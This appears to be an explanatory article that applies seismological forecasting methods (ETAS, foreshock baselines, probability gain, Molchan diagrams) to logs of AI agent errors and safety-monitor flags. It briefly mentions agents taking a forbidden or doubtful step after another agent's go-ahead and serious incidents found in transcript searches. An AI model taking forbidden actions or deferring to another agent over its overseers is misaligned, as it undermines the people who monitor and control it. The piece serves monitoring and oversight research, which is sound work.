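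Errors by AI agents seem to cluster within a session beyond what the model, the task type and the age of the session explain. The study does not establish that one error causes the next, because missing records, changes in activity and hidden differences in task difficulty can also produce clustering, as Yan and colleagues point out. They also warn against reading the fitted coefficients for the second collection as branching ratios. The errors they studied are mostly mundane, far from the misbehavior that a safety monitor looks for. The control model they build on these results holds the distribution of severity fixed, so past incidents change how often new ones occur but not how severe they are. They chose this as a simplification and did not test it, and whether severity is independent of history in AI logs remains open.

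No comparable fit exists for a whole fleet of agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) presents a model of such a fleet, in which agents can set each other off and a common shock can also hit all those that share a foundation model. These are the two mechanisms that cannot be distinguished using dates alone. The model's parameters are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, name calibration against data from real deployments as the central open problem.

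### Where the baseline goes wrong

A background rate that changes without the analyst's knowledge looks like triggering. In the earlier example of the faulty test environment, where no flag triggers another, the weekly counts have a mean of 9.8 and a variance of 80.4, so the variance-to-mean ratio is 8.2. In a Hawkes process with short delays, this ratio over a long period is $1/(1-\eta)^2$. An analyst who set that expression equal to 8.2 would conclude that $\eta$ is about 0.65. The model's forecasts might still be decent, but staff who relied on it would choose the wrong remedy.

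Incomplete records cause a different error. After a large earthquake, overlapping signals hide many small aftershocks, and the smallest detectable magnitude takes time to return to normal. *The Relevance of Foreshocks in Earthquake Triggering* (Lippiello, Godano and de Arcangelis, 2019) imitates this by deleting small events from simulated catalogs soon after large ones, and notes that such gaps can create correlations between the magnitudes of successive earthquakes. A log of AI flags could have the same problem if reviewers fall behind during a burst and record only the worst cases, or if software merges similar alerts. With the mild flags missing, the remaining ones look more severe than usual, and severity no longer appears independent from one flag to the next. This happens during bursts, when people are already most inclined to believe that independence has failed.

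A monitor that misses some events at all times also distorts the estimated branching ratio, because flags triggered by a missed event can be mistaken for background. If the monitor records a random half of the events in a process with a true branching ratio of 0.6, the variance of the recorded counts matches a ratio of about 0.47. Improving the monitor would therefore raise the estimated ratio even if the agents' behavior stayed the same.

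The severity scale is a weak point of any AI version of ETAS. Earthquake magnitude is a physical measurement on a continuous scale, and the Gutenberg–Richter law lets seismologists estimate the frequency of large earthquakes from that of small ones. A thousand earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more imply about one of magnitude 6 or more. Severity levels for AI flags are a handful of categories assigned by a language model or a reviewer, and no known law connects the frequency of the mildest flags with that of the most severe. The rate of one severe event per 10,000 flags in the burst example was an assumption. OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the top level, which is compatible with a severe-event rate of up to about three in 1,000, even if the monitor missed nothing. At that upper rate, the 65 flags expected after the burst would include 0.2 severe events on average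 instead of 0.0065. The ratio of 1.86 stays the same because the unknown share of severe events cancels out, but the decision to stop the agents probably depends on the expected number of severe events.

Staff also respond to bursts of flags by repairing a fault or shutting down a group of agents, which reduces the number of later flags. A standard Hawkes process cannot represent this because past events can only raise its rate. Laub and colleagues describe nonlinear versions that allow events to suppress one another. A simpler remedy is to record when staff intervened and let the triggering weaken from then on. Without either remedy, a company that reacts quickly will estimate a low branching ratio and may take it as proof that its agents need little supervision.

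A baseline whose background rate can vary freely will fit a genuine warning as well as ordinary changes in the background. Two weeks of unusual behavior before a serious incident would be modeled as two weeks of high background, leaving nothing for a precursor to explain. An extreme example is ETAFS, an extension of the ETAS model in which a cluster of smaller earthquakes comes before each event. Lippiello and colleagues proposed it after finding more foreshocks in real catalogs than ETAS produces. ETAFS matches the catalogs well, but its rate depends on earthquakes that have not happened yet, so it cannot be used for forecasting, and a test that used it as the baseline would find nothing unusual about the extra foreshocks.

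A baseline for AI flags should therefore include only what the company knows independently of the flags, such as exposure, model versions, detector changes and interventions, plus triggering with a decay time chosen in advance or estimated from earlier data. This baseline will omit some hidden faults, so the flags they cause will look surprising. That error is tolerable because staff can investigate a surprising burst and find the fault, but they won't investigate a warning that the baseline counts as ordinary.

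## What happened when earthquake precursors were tested against clustering?

Between 2019 and 2021, three teams of seismologists searched the same catalog of southern California earthquakes for unusual activity in the 20 days before larger ones. One team found it before 72% of the larger earthquakes, another before 33%, and the third before 19%. The teams studied much the same earthquakes and used the same 1% threshold for statistical significance. Most of the difference came from their choice of baseline, meaning what each team counted as ordinary activity.

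Laboratory experiments and theories of how earthquakes start suggest that almost every earthquake should have foreshocks, but most catalogs showed them before fewer than half. Perhaps the missing foreshocks were too small to detect. Researchers could check this with a new catalog, built by searching old recordings for fainter copies of the shaking from about 284,000 known earthquakes. For 2008 to 2017, the standard catalog lists about 179,000 earthquakes, while the new one lists 899,000 or 1.8 million, depending on how closely the copies have to match.

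### One catalog, three baselines

Trugman and Ross (2019), in *Pervasive Foreshock Activity Across Southern California*, examined 46 mainshocks (the largest earthquakes in their clusters) of magnitude 4 or more. For each one, they counted the earthquakes within 10 kilometers during the previous 20 days and used the rest of the preceding year to estimate the local background rate. If a Poisson process with that rate would produce a count at least that high less than 1% of the time, they concluded that the mainshock had foreshocks. By this standard, 33 of the 46 had foreshocks, compared with 22 in the standard catalog, so better detection seemed to have revealed many foreshocks that the standard catalog missed.

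The comparison is biased because the count includes triggered earthquakes and the baseline leaves them out. The example log from the previous section averages 5 flags a day, 2 of them background, so a typical 20-day period has 100 flags, 40 of them background. The same method would compare those 100 flags with a Poisson process with a mean of 40, which exceeds 56 less than 1% of the time. An average period would therefore appear to be a highly significant anomaly.

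Van den Ende and Ampuero reanalyzed the 46 mainshocks in *On the statistical significance of foreshock sequences in Southern California* (2020), using a baseline that allows for bursts. They fitted a gamma distribution to the gaps between successive earthquakes, which produces many more very short gaps than a Poisson process, and drew gaps from it at random to simulate 50,000 periods of 20 days. Only 15 mainshocks (33%) had significantly more earthquakes before them than expected under this baseline. When they replaced the simulated counts with actual counts from earlier 20-day periods in the year before each mainshock, the number fell to 10 (22%).

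Khan, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Mainshock Selection, Earthquake Catalog and Definition on Foreshock Rate Estimates*, later rebuilt both teams' methods and also checked how often the signal appeared when no mainshock followed. In the year before the mainshocks, the local count was above the gamma baseline's 1% threshold 16% of the time, when an accurate baseline would have given about 1%. Roughly half of the 15 successes could therefore be coincidence, which leaves about 18% of mainshocks with foreshocks that the background does not explain. The gamma baseline still clusters too weakly because it draws each gap between earthquakes independently, whereas in a real aftershock sequence one short gap tends to follow another.

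ETAS does not have that weakness. Moutote and colleagues used it in a 2021 test that Khan and colleagues include in their comparison. They selected 53 mainshocks, fitted the model separately to ten years of earthquakes around each, and added up the fitted rate over the 20 days before the mainshock to get an expected number of earthquakes. That rate rises after every earthquake, including those within the 20 days, so ordinary triggering raises both the expected and the observed numbers. Ten mainshocks (19%) still had significantly more earthquakes before them than expected.

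For seven of those ten mainshocks, equally large or larger departures from ETAS were fairly common at the same place, occurring in more than 1% of all 20-day periods over the decade. That leaves three of the 53 mainshocks with an anomaly that was rare for its location. The 1% cutoff is arbitrary, and a 1.5% cutoff would have left five.

| Baseline for the 20 days | Mainshocks with significantly more earthquakes |
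|---|---|
| Constant rate of background earthquakes | 33 of 46 (72%) |
| Randomly drawn gaps that allow bursts | 15 of 46 (33%) |
| Actual counts from the preceding year | 10 of 46 (22%) |
| ETAS | 10 of 53 (19%) |
| ETAS, with an anomaly rare for the location | 3 of 53 (6%) |

Moutote's team found that significant anomalies were about six times as common just before mainshocks as at other times. In simulated ETAS catalogs, which include no process that prepares for a mainshock, they were still about twice as common, because earthquakes of every size become more frequent after a burst. Clustering thus accounts for about a factor of two, and the rest of the increase needs another explanation.

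### Holding the mainshocks fixed

The percentages in the table are not strictly comparable, because the teams also used different mainshocks and different versions of the catalog. Khan and colleagues therefore applied several definitions of a foreshock to a single set of 74 mainshocks. Using the stricter version of the enhanced catalog, which leaves out events too small to detect reliably, they found foreshocks before 51% of the mainshocks with the constant-rate baseline, 23% with the gamma baseline and 27% with the actual counts. When they counted any earthquake of magnitude 3 or more in the 20 days before a mainshock as a foreshock, the figure was 35%.

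The choice of mainshocks could shift the result by about 20 percentage points. The magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake struck just south of the US–Mexico border in 2010 and set off a long aftershock sequence. Earlier studies had rules to keep aftershocks out of the list of mainshocks, but when Khan's team applied two of these rules to the whole region, each left some aftershocks in the list. An aftershock of a great earthquake usually has other aftershocks shortly before it, and these look like foreshocks if it is counted as a mainshock. Aftershocks can also hide real foreshocks, because they raise the detection threshold if they fall in the year that sets the baseline.

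Both errors are easy to make with a log of AI incidents. If one faulty test environment produces five incidents in a week and an analyst treats each as a separate target incident, the last four will each seem to have an obvious precursor. If that week falls in the period used to fit the baseline, a later warning may look ordinary.

Khan's team also calculated how much alarm time each definition would need as a warning system. An *alarm* is a period when a mainshock is considered more likely than usual under a stated rule. The team declared a 20-day alarm whenever the signal appeared in the year before a mainshock. With the constant-rate baseline, alarms were on 31% of the time. Random alarms covering that much time would catch 31% of mainshocks, which makes the baseline's score of 51% less impressive. The actual-counts baseline caught 24% of mainshocks with alarms on only 3% of the time,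 and the magnitude 3 rule caught 33% with alarms on 8% of the time.

These figures overstate how well all the rules would work in practice, because the team looked only within 10 kilometers of places where a mainshock did occur. A real warning system would also have to watch everywhere else, including places with many small earthquakes and no large one. Khan and colleagues expect that alarms would then be on for more of the time.

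### What better detection adds

Trugman and Ross had concluded that better detection reveals foreshocks before many more mainshocks, but that conclusion depended on their baseline. When Khan's team switched from the standard catalog to the enhanced catalogs and kept the smallest events, the share of mainshocks with foreshocks rose from 46% to around 60% under the constant-rate baseline. Under either baseline that allows for bursts, only two to six of the 74 mainshocks went from having no foreshocks to having some.

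Cui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Foreshock Identification Depend on Seismic Monitoring Capability?*, tested how removing small earthquakes from a catalog affects the search for foreshocks. They started with nearly complete records down to magnitude 1.5 for 32 California mainshocks of magnitude 5 or more, then deleted the smaller earthquakes step by step until only those of magnitude 3 or more remained. A rule that counts any earthquake within 10 kilometers and 20 days as a foreshock found foreshocks before more than 80% of the mainshocks at the start and about 40% at the end. Many of the extra "foreshocks" in the fuller catalogs were background events that happened to be nearby. Two other methods gave steadier results. Comparing with past counts found foreshocks before 20% to 30% of the mainshocks throughout, and linking each earthquake to its most likely parent found them before around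 40%.

Small events did help to show whether foreshocks were more than ordinary triggering. The parent-linking method had found foreshocks before 14 of the mainshocks. With the full records, eight of those 14 sequences contained more earthquakes than ETAS could account for. As the team deleted small events, several of the eight no longer showed an excess, because ETAS had fewer events from which to estimate the amount of triggering. Cui and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the disagreement in the literature. Studies that found ordinary triggering sufficient typically used catalogs without the small events, while studies that found an excess often used catalogs that included them.

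Better detection can also create false signals. In the larger version of the enhanced catalog, Moutote's team found bursts of false detections that started or ended exactly at midnight. The software set its detection threshold separately for each day, so on some days it let through far more noise. The team switched to the stricter version, which has half as many events and few such bursts. An AI monitor whose threshold adjusts daily to traffic volume could produce similar bursts.

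Nobody knows which earthquakes in a real catalog are foreshocks, so researchers also test their methods on simulated catalogs with known answers. In one such test, the simulation gave foreshocks to about half the mainshocks. Cui's parent-linking method classified 82% of mainshocks correctly, while the comparison with past counts classified 65% correctly, mostly because it missed small foreshocks. A method can therefore give stable results across catalogs and still be wrong about a third of the time. *Is the Number of Foreshocks Underestimated?* (2026) adds precursors to its simulated catalogs. It uses ETAFS, the model in which each event can have its own foreshocks, as a benchmark for testing whether methods that sort earthquakes into clusters undercount foreshocks that depend on the coming mainshock.

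### Cascade or slow slip?

There are two competing explanations for foreshocks. In the *cascade* explanation, earthquakes trigger one another in the ordinary way ETAS describes, and one of them happens to be large. In the *slow-slip* explanation, part of the fault begins to slide gradually, without shaking the ground. This sliding sets off small earthquakes and also prepares the large one. Similarly, flags may trigger each other or share a hidden fault. Only slow slip could give a warning beyond what ETAS already forecasts.

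The best evidence for cascades is that they leave little unexplained. ETAS accounts for the activity before 43 of Moutote's 53 mainshocks without assuming any preparatory process. *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026), a review, attributes much of the observed foreshock behavior to ordinary clustering. It also traces several reported failures of ETAS to choices in the analysis, such as fitting the model to quiet periods or ignoring the small earthquakes that go missing from catalogs just after large ones. Either choice can make the simulated clustering too weak, which makes real foreshocks look excessive.

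Some apparent signs of preparation also come from how researchers select data. Seismic activity that moves toward the site of a coming earthquake would naturally suggest slow slip. In Helmstetter and Sornette's *Foreshocks Explained by Cascades of Triggered Seismicity* (2003), selecting events up to ten years before a mainshock and up to 100 kilometers from it produced this pattern spuriously, because such a large window includes many unrelated background events.

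Some of the evidence that slow slip precedes earthquakes is direct rather than statistical. In the laboratory, blocks of rock pressed together often slip a little before they slip abruptly, and theories of friction predict the same. Satellite positioning stations recorded ground movement for months before the magnitude 8.2 earthquake off Iquique, Chile, in 2014, although seismologists still disagree about how much of it was slow slip and how much came from the foreshocks. *Regional Characteristics of Observable Foreshocks* (Wetzler, Brodsky and colleagues, 2022) recounts that foreshocks there, and before the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan, moved toward the place where the main rupture began. But such direct observations exist for only a few earthquakes.

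The Californian catalogs offer indirect support. Cui and colleagues found that the largest foreshock was usually within two magnitude units of its mainshock, a smaller difference than in ETAS simulations. ETAS could not explain many of the sequences with a small difference, and they take this as a sign that slow slip or moving fluids drove some of them.

An excess over ETAS can have causes other than a fault preparing for a large earthquake. Manganiello, Herrmann and Marzocchi (2023), in *New Physical Implications From Revisiting Foreshock Activity in Southern California*, also found sequences that ETAS could not explain, mostly in areas where a lot of heat flows up through the crust. Such areas are known for *swarms*, bursts of similar-sized earthquakes that often end without a large one. Elsewhere, foreshocks generally behaved as ETAS predicts. The unexplained sequences also came mostly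 before mainshocks below magnitude 5.5. Manganiello and colleagues conclude that the anomalies reflect swarm activity driven by heat, not the start of a coming rupture.

This is probably the dispute's most useful result for anyone who monitors AI. The sequences were real, statistically significant against a good baseline, and followed by mainshocks, but they were better evidence about the location than about what would happen next. A test environment that keeps producing odd bursts would look the same in a log, so before treating one of its bursts as a warning, staff should check how many earlier ones were not followed by an incident.

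Sometimes the same earthquake supports both explanations. Bouchon and colleagues argued in 2011 that the foreshocks of the 1999 İzmit earthquake in Turkey were part of a long, slow preparation. In 2018 Ellsworth and Bulut reinterpreted them as a triggered cascade. The two processes may also interact. Université Côte d'Azur's *When Small Tremors Trigger Major Earthquakes* (2026) describes laboratory experiments in which foreshocks directly influenced how the main rupture began. If natural faults behave the same way, foreshocks can result from the preparation and also help to complete it.

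### A useless rule that passed a significance test

Long before the Californian dispute, some researchers used significance tests to support claims that they could predict earthquakes. In *Testing earthquake predictions*, Luen and Stark (2008) showed how little such a test can mean by constructing a rule that is clearly not a discovery. After every earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more worldwide, the rule predicts another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometers.

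Luen and Stark applied it to a global catalog for 2000 to 2004, which contained 2,013 earthquakes of that size. Of these, 320 came soon and close enough after another one. Many were aftershocks of something larger, so they didn't count any earthquake that had followed a larger one within the same time and distance. That left 85 successes, or about 4% of the earthquakes. The alarms covered at most 0.036% of the space and time in the study.

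To find out how many successes chance would produce, they used a method common in the field. They left the alarms unchanged and shuffled the dates of the earthquakes, keeping each one's location and magnitude. The rule had 85 successes, while none of the 1,000 shuffled catalogs had more than 48, which gives a *P*-value below 0.001. By the usual standard, this is strong evidence that a prediction method works.

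The rule nevertheless missed 96% of the earthquakes and used no information beyond the fact that earthquakes cluster. Shuffling the dates destroys the clustering, so almost any rule that follows recent earthquakes will do better on the real catalog than on a shuffled one. The test is also flawed because it keeps the alarms fixed when it moves the earthquakes, even though the rule would have produced different alarms if the earthquakes had happened at different times. The low *P*-value only rules out the hypothesis that earthquakes don't cluster, which seismologists already knew was false.

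The result also depends on the amount of data. With data from 2004 only and a magnitude threshold of 5.8, the rule had 7 successes among 207 earthquakes and a *P*-value of 0.041. A larger catalog made the same uninformative rule look more convincing. A company with millions of sessions could easily get an extremely small *P*-value for a signal that only tracks recent activity.

Published claims relied on similar tests. Luen and Stark cite a 1999 paper by Kossobokov and colleagues, who reported predicting four of the five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more around the Pacific between 1992 and 1997, with a significance level above 99%. The significance calculation assumed that earthquakes occur at a constant rate over time, so it could not show whether the predictions had merit. Luen and Stark recommend instead leaving the earthquakes as they happened and comparing a proposed method with a simple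 automatic rule like their own. They compare this to weather forecasting, where a meteorologist is useful only if they do better than predicting that tomorrow will be like today.

In 1997, Andrew Michael, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey, measured how clustering affects tests of proposed earthquake precursors. He compared the record of a proposed method based on very-low-frequency radio signals with three kinds of simulated catalog, which differed in how strongly the earthquakes clustered. The statistical significance of the method's successes fell as the clustering increased. Researchers can therefore discard a method that fails a test against weakly clustered simulations, but if it passes, they still have to test it against simulations that cluster as much as real earthquakes do.

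The International Association of Seismology and Physics of the Earth's Interior invited researchers to nominate precursors of any kind for expert review. By 1994 it had received 40 nominations, rejected 31 and accepted five for its list of significant precursors. Acceptance did not mean that a precursor could reliably forecast earthquakes, because a signal can be a genuine precursor of some earthquakes and still be absent before most.

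### What carries over to logs of AI behavior

Whether anomalies look like precursors depends on the baseline just as much for AI incidents as for earthquakes, because the dependence comes from the statistics of clustered events, not the properties of rock. A company that assumed a constant rate of anomalies might even find more "precursors" after installing a more sensitive monitor, as Trugman and Ross did with the enhanced earthquake catalog.

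Far less of the evidence carries over to AI incidents. The Californian teams had ten years of records and up to 1.8 million earthquakes, but they could study only 46 to 74 mainshocks, too few to answer questions about the larger ones. In Khan and colleagues' set, five of the nine mainshocks of magnitude 5 or more had foreshocks, a higher share than among the smaller ones. The odds ratio was 4.2, with a 99% interval from 0.6 to 27.5, so the difference could easily be chance. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found four serious incidents of the kind it was looking for, which is too few to establish a reliable pattern of precursors, whatever baseline is used.

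Faults also change little from one decade to the next, so seismologists can fit a model to old earthquakes and apply it to new ones. A company that replaces its AI models every few months has only short logs from different systems. It can pool the logs only by assuming that something stays constant across those systems, such as how quickly one error leads to another within a session.

The share of earthquakes preceded by foreshocks varies by region. Wetzler and colleagues compared eight regions using the same minimum magnitude. With methods that let the length of a cluster vary, 43% to 56% of mainshocks in Italy had at least one foreshock, compared with 14% to 41% in regions such as Turkey, Greece and Costa Rica. If the rate differs this much between places governed by the same physics, a rate measured on one AI model is weak evidence of the rate in its successor.

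Earthquakes caused by industry are a closer comparison in one respect, because people control the cause. *Tiny tremors can't always warn when fracking will trigger a bigger quake* (Gramling, 2026) reports on a study of 70,000 earthquakes linked to fracking, in which companies inject fluid underground to release oil or gas. Tiny tremors often came before the larger earthquakes, which would give operators a reason to stop injecting, but some larger earthquakes came without that warning. A company can likewise pause its AI agents after a burst of flags, but it should expect some incidents to happen without one.

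The greatest advantage of studying AI incidents rather than earthquakes is that developers can come close to rerunning the same situation, if they have kept the model, the transcript and a copy of the environment. OpenAI, for example, could replay the session in which a hesitating agent took a doubtful step after another agent's go-ahead, many times with the message and many times without it, to measure how much the message mattered. Seismologists can't return a fault to an earlier state, remove one small earthquake and see whether the large one still happens.

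Rarer outcomes require more replays. If the agent takes the forbidden step in 1% of replays without the message and 3% with it, about 770 replays of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000, it would take about 235,000 of each. Replays are therefore practical for studying the mild and moderate steps that may lead to an incident, but much less so for studying the rarest incidents.

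A replay also reproduces only what the developers saved. Outside websites change, other agents may have been running at the same time, and a model may behave differently in a reconstruction than in the original session. The less complete the records, the more developers have to infer the cause from a sequence of events that happened only once, as seismologists do.

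## How is the probability gain of a signal calculated?

The three foreshock rules that Khan and colleagues compared predicted 51%, 33% and 24% of mainshocks, with alarms on for 31%, 8% and 3% of the time. *Probability gain* puts such results on a single scale. It is the probability of a target incident given the signal, divided by its probability under a reference model. The same signal can have a gain of 4 against one reference model and close to 1 against another, so a gain means little unless the reference model is named.

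### Gain over a constant rate

The simplest reference model gives every week the same probability of a target incident. Let $I$ mean that a week contains an incident and $A$ that the week is under alarm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, gives

$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid I)\,P(I)}{P(A)}$$

Dividing both sides by $P(I)$ leaves the gain on the left:

$$G = \frac{P(I \mid A)}{P(I)} = \frac{P(A \mid I)}{P(A)} = \frac{\text{hit rate}}{\text{alarm fraction}}$$

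If no week has more than one incident, $P(A \mid I)$ is the hit rate, the share of incidents that fall inside alarms. $P(A)$ is the alarm fraction, the share of weeks under alarm. The three foreshock rules therefore have gains of about 1.6, 4 and 8, and the rules with higher hit rates have lower gains.

Suppose a company has a log of 200 weeks with 10 target incidents, each in a different week. A flag-based rule put 20 of the weeks under alarm, and 4 of the incidents fell in those weeks. The hit rate is 40% and the alarm fraction is 10%, so the gain is 4. Dividing the share of alarm weeks that had an incident (4 of 20, or 20%) by the share of all weeks that had one (10 of 200, or 5%) gives the same answer.

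Weeks without an alarm also have a gain. Shebalin, Narteau and Holschneider, in *From Alarm-Based to Rate-Based Earthquake Forecast Models*, calculate it as the share of incidents missed divided by the share of time without an alarm. Here the gain is $0.6/0.9 = 0.67$, so the probability of an incident falls from 5% to 3.3% in a week without an alarm. Such a week is only mildly reassuring because the rule misses most incidents.

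A large gain does not make an incident likely. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, which the Italian government convened after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, gave the example of a probability that rises from 0.01% to 1%. The gain is 100, but there is still a 99% chance that no earthquake follows. *Foreshocks and time-dependent earthquake hazard assessment in southern California* (Jones, 1985) reports that an earthquake of magnitude 3 or more briefly raises the local hazard by several orders of magnitude, but the chance that a mainshock of magnitude 5 or more follows is below 1%. After a magnitude 5 earthquake, that chance is about 6.5%.

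The base rate also caps the gain, since no probability exceeds 1. If the chance of an incident each week is 5%, even a perfect signal has a gain of only 20. This makes gains hard to compare between incidents of very different frequency. A gain of 15 would be excellent for this incident but poor for one that happens once in a thousand years.

### Information gain

*Information gain* is the logarithm of the probability gain. In base 2 it is measured in bits, so a probability gain of 4 is 2 bits and a gain of 100 is about 6.6 bits. Logarithms are convenient because they let us add bits instead of multiplying gains.

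For a forecast that covers many situations, the usual score is the average information gain over the events that happened. Kagan (2008), in *Testing long-term earthquake forecasts*, gives the example of a region with three zones. One zone has 40% of the earthquakes in 10% of the area, so a map that shows this has a gain of 4 there over a map that spreads the risk evenly. Another has 50% of the earthquakes in 50% of the area, a gain of 1. The last has 10% of the earthquakes in 40% of the area, a gain of 0.25. The average per earthquake is

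$$0.4 \log_2 4 + 0.5 \log_2 1 + 0.1 \log_2 0.25 = 0.6 \text{ bits}$$

which corresponds to a typical gain of about 1.5. Anyone who reported only the best zone would quote 4 and leave out the earthquakes that struck where the map showed little danger. On the same scale, the history of errors in Yan and colleagues' coding sessions was worth 0.28 bits per error.

Kagan's forecasts for two regions of the western Pacific scored between 2.4 and 3.4 bits per earthquake, a probability gain of roughly 5 to 10 over random guessing. But Kagan notes that extending either region into seismically quiet areas would increase the score significantly. The forecast would get credit for expecting few earthquakes in those areas, even though it would be no better at telling one active place from another.

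### Gain over the clustering baseline

A constant rate is too easy to beat when incidents cluster. The more useful figure is the gain over the clustering baseline:

$$G_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{\text{target incidents observed during alarms}}{\text{target incidents the baseline forecasts for the same alarms}}$$

To get the denominator, an analyst runs the baseline at the start of each alarm week, using everything in the log up to that moment, including the flags that set off the alarm, and adds up the numbers of incidents it forecasts. If the analyst leaves those flags out, the baseline will forecast too few incidents for the alarm weeks, and ordinary triggering will look like a warning.

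In the 200-week example, the constant rate forecasts one incident for the 20 alarm weeks, and four occurred. Suppose the clustering baseline forecasts three for those weeks and seven for the other 180. Its forecast for the alarm weeks is higher because the alarms mostly follow bursts. The gain over this baseline is $4/3 = 1.33$. Clustering accounts for a factor of 3 in the original gain of 4 (1.58 of the 2 bits), and the signal accounts for the remaining factor of 1.33 (0.42 bits).

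The four hits also become much less surprising. If the number of incidents in the alarm weeks follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the chance of four or more is

$$1 - e^{-1}\left(1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{6}\right) = 0.019$$

With mean 3, it is

$$1 - e^{-3}\left(1 + 3 + \tfrac{9}{2} + \tfrac{27}{6}\right) = 0.35$$

If the alarms added nothing to the baseline, a result that passes the usual 5% test against a constant rate would still occur about a third of the time.

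Zechar and Jordan (2008), in *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*, use a slightly different calculation, which holds the total number of incidents fixed. If $N$ incidents happened and the reference model gives each a probability $\tau$ of falling inside an alarm, the chance of $h$ or more hits is

$$\sum_{k=h}^{N} \binom{N}{k} \tau^k (1-\tau)^{N-k}$$

The probability of at least four hits out of ten by chance is 0.013 under the constant rate ($\tau = 0.1$) and 0.35 under the clustering baseline ($\tau = 0.3$). The rule would have needed six hits to pass the 5% test against the clustering baseline.

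Published earthquake forecasts often lose much of their advantage against a better reference. Zechar and Jordan tested forecasts of Californian earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more from a ten-year experiment. Neither a pattern-recognition method nor the official national hazard map did significantly better than a simple map of where earthquakes had happened before. Mohammadigheymasi, Mousavi and Pombo (2026), in *ANADEF*, combined such a map with an indicator of stress in the crust to forecast where earthquakes would strike in the Zagros mountains of Iran. With 28% of the region under alarm, 93% of the earthquakes fell inside the alarm area, a gain of 3.3 over a forecast that treats all parts of the region as equally likely to have an earthquake. The map of past activity alone needed 34% of the region to include the same share, so adding the stress indicator reduced the alarm area by six percentage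 points. Even this comparison favours the indicator, because the team chose the alarm thresholds using the same earthquakes.

The gain over the baseline can also be used to forecast incidents during an alarm. Shebalin and colleagues multiply the reference model's rate by the gain, so if the clustering baseline forecasts 0.15 incidents for a week and the alarm is on, the combined forecast is 0.2. This works only if the gain stays constant over time, which they call a strong assumption. The assumption is even stronger for AI agents, because a gain measured on one model version may not hold for the next.

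Analysts should also compare the forecast with the count outside the alarms. In the example, the baseline predicted seven incidents for the other weeks and six happened, so it seems about right overall. If twelve had happened, the baseline would have been too low everywhere, and a gain of 1.33 inside the alarms would have reflected that error rather than the signal.

### Reading a Molchan diagram

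Most rules have a setting that someone has to choose, such as how many flags set off an alarm or how long it lasts. Making the rule more sensitive catches more incidents but keeps the alarm on longer. The *Molchan diagram*, which seismologists have used since the 1990s, shows this trade-off across all settings. The horizontal axis is the alarm fraction $\tau$, and the vertical axis is the miss rate $\nu$, the share of incidents outside alarms.

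A rule that never raises an alarm is in the top left corner, where the alarm fraction is 0 and the miss rate is 1, and a permanent alarm is in the bottom right. Random alarms fall, on average, on the diagonal between these corners, since random alarms that cover 30% of the time catch 30% of the incidents. A useful rule falls below the diagonal because it misses fewer incidents than random alarms that cover the same fraction of the time.

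The gain is the steepness of the straight line from the top left corner to the rule's point:

$$G = \frac{1 - \nu}{\tau}$$

In the 200-week example, the rule's point is at $\tau = 0.1$ and $\nu = 0.6$. The line from the corner to this point drops 0.4 over a horizontal distance of 0.1, so its slope is 4. The same diagram can show the gain over the clustering baseline if the horizontal axis measures the share of incidents that the baseline forecasts for the alarm weeks, instead of the share of weeks. The point then moves right to $\tau = 0.3$, close to the diagonal, and the slope falls to 1.33.

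Biondini, D'Orazio and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-prospective earthquake forecasting experiment in Italy*, drew such diagrams for several forecasting methods, using 34 Italian earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more between 2005 and 2022. One method simply declares an alarm in a grid cell after any earthquake of about magnitude 4.2 to 4.8, much like the automatic rule that Luen and Stark built. Longer alarms catch more earthquakes at a lower gain:

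| Length of each alarm | Earthquakes caught | Share of space and time under alarm | Gain over a constant, even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 16 of 34 | 0.01% | about 4,700 |
| 3 months | 25 of 34 | 0.95% | 77 |
| 1 year | 27 of 34 | 3.4% | 23 |

Even the gain in the thousands probably reflects little more than clustering.

The gains in the table are averages over the whole alarm, so they hide how little the later months contribute. Extending the alarm from three months to a year catches two more earthquakes but covers another 2.45% of space and time, so the gain of the extra nine months is only about 2.4. Shebalin and colleagues call this local slope of the curve the *differential probability gain*. It is more informative than the average for a company deciding when to end an alarm.

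Zechar and Jordan summarize the whole curve by the area above it, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect method. A method with a higher score can still do worse when alarms are rare. In the Italian test, ETAS scored 0.97, while a method that tracks the ratio of small to large earthquakes scored 0.88, but the second method did better when alarms covered less than about 2% to 4% of space and time. That range matters to a company that can restrict its agents for only one week in fifty.

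The horizontal axis can also mislead when some parts of a system are more dangerous than others. Suppose cyber evaluations make up 5% of a company's sessions and produce 80% of its target incidents. A rule that keeps every evaluation under permanent alarm has a hit rate of 80% and an alarm fraction of 5%, for a gain of 16, although it doesn't indicate *when* an incident will happen. Molchan (2008), in *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction*, proves that all random alarms lie on the diagonal only if each part of the system is weighted by its share of target incidents. That weighting raises the rule's alarm fraction to 80% and lowers its gain to 1. Biondini and colleagues lowered the gain of the three-month alarms from 77 to 47 with a similar correction.

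A curve based on few incidents will dip below the diagonal somewhere by luck. In the 200-week example, the hit rate exceeds the alarm fraction by 0.3. If the company fixed the alarm fraction at 10% beforehand, a useless rule would do that well 1.3% of the time, as calculated above. If the company drew the whole curve for a useless rule and then picked the best point, it would find a difference of at least 0.3 about 14% of the time, according to the distribution Molchan gives for this case.

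### The probability that a flag is a warning

Staff who see a flag want to know the chance that an incident will follow. Agnew and Jones (1991), in *Prediction probabilities from foreshocks*, derived a formula for the corresponding question about earthquakes. They divided small earthquakes near a major fault into foreshocks, which a mainshock always follows, and background earthquakes, which it never follows. Nobody can tell the two apart when they happen, but the probability that a new one is a foreshock is

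$$P(C \mid F \cup B) = \frac{P(F \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(F \mid C)\,P(C) + P(B)}$$

Here $P(C)$ is the long-term probability of the mainshock, $P(F \mid C)$ is the share of mainshocks with a foreshock, and $P(B)$ is the probability of a background earthquake, all for the same short period. The numerator is the rate of foreshocks, and the denominator is the rate of all small earthquakes that could be foreshocks.

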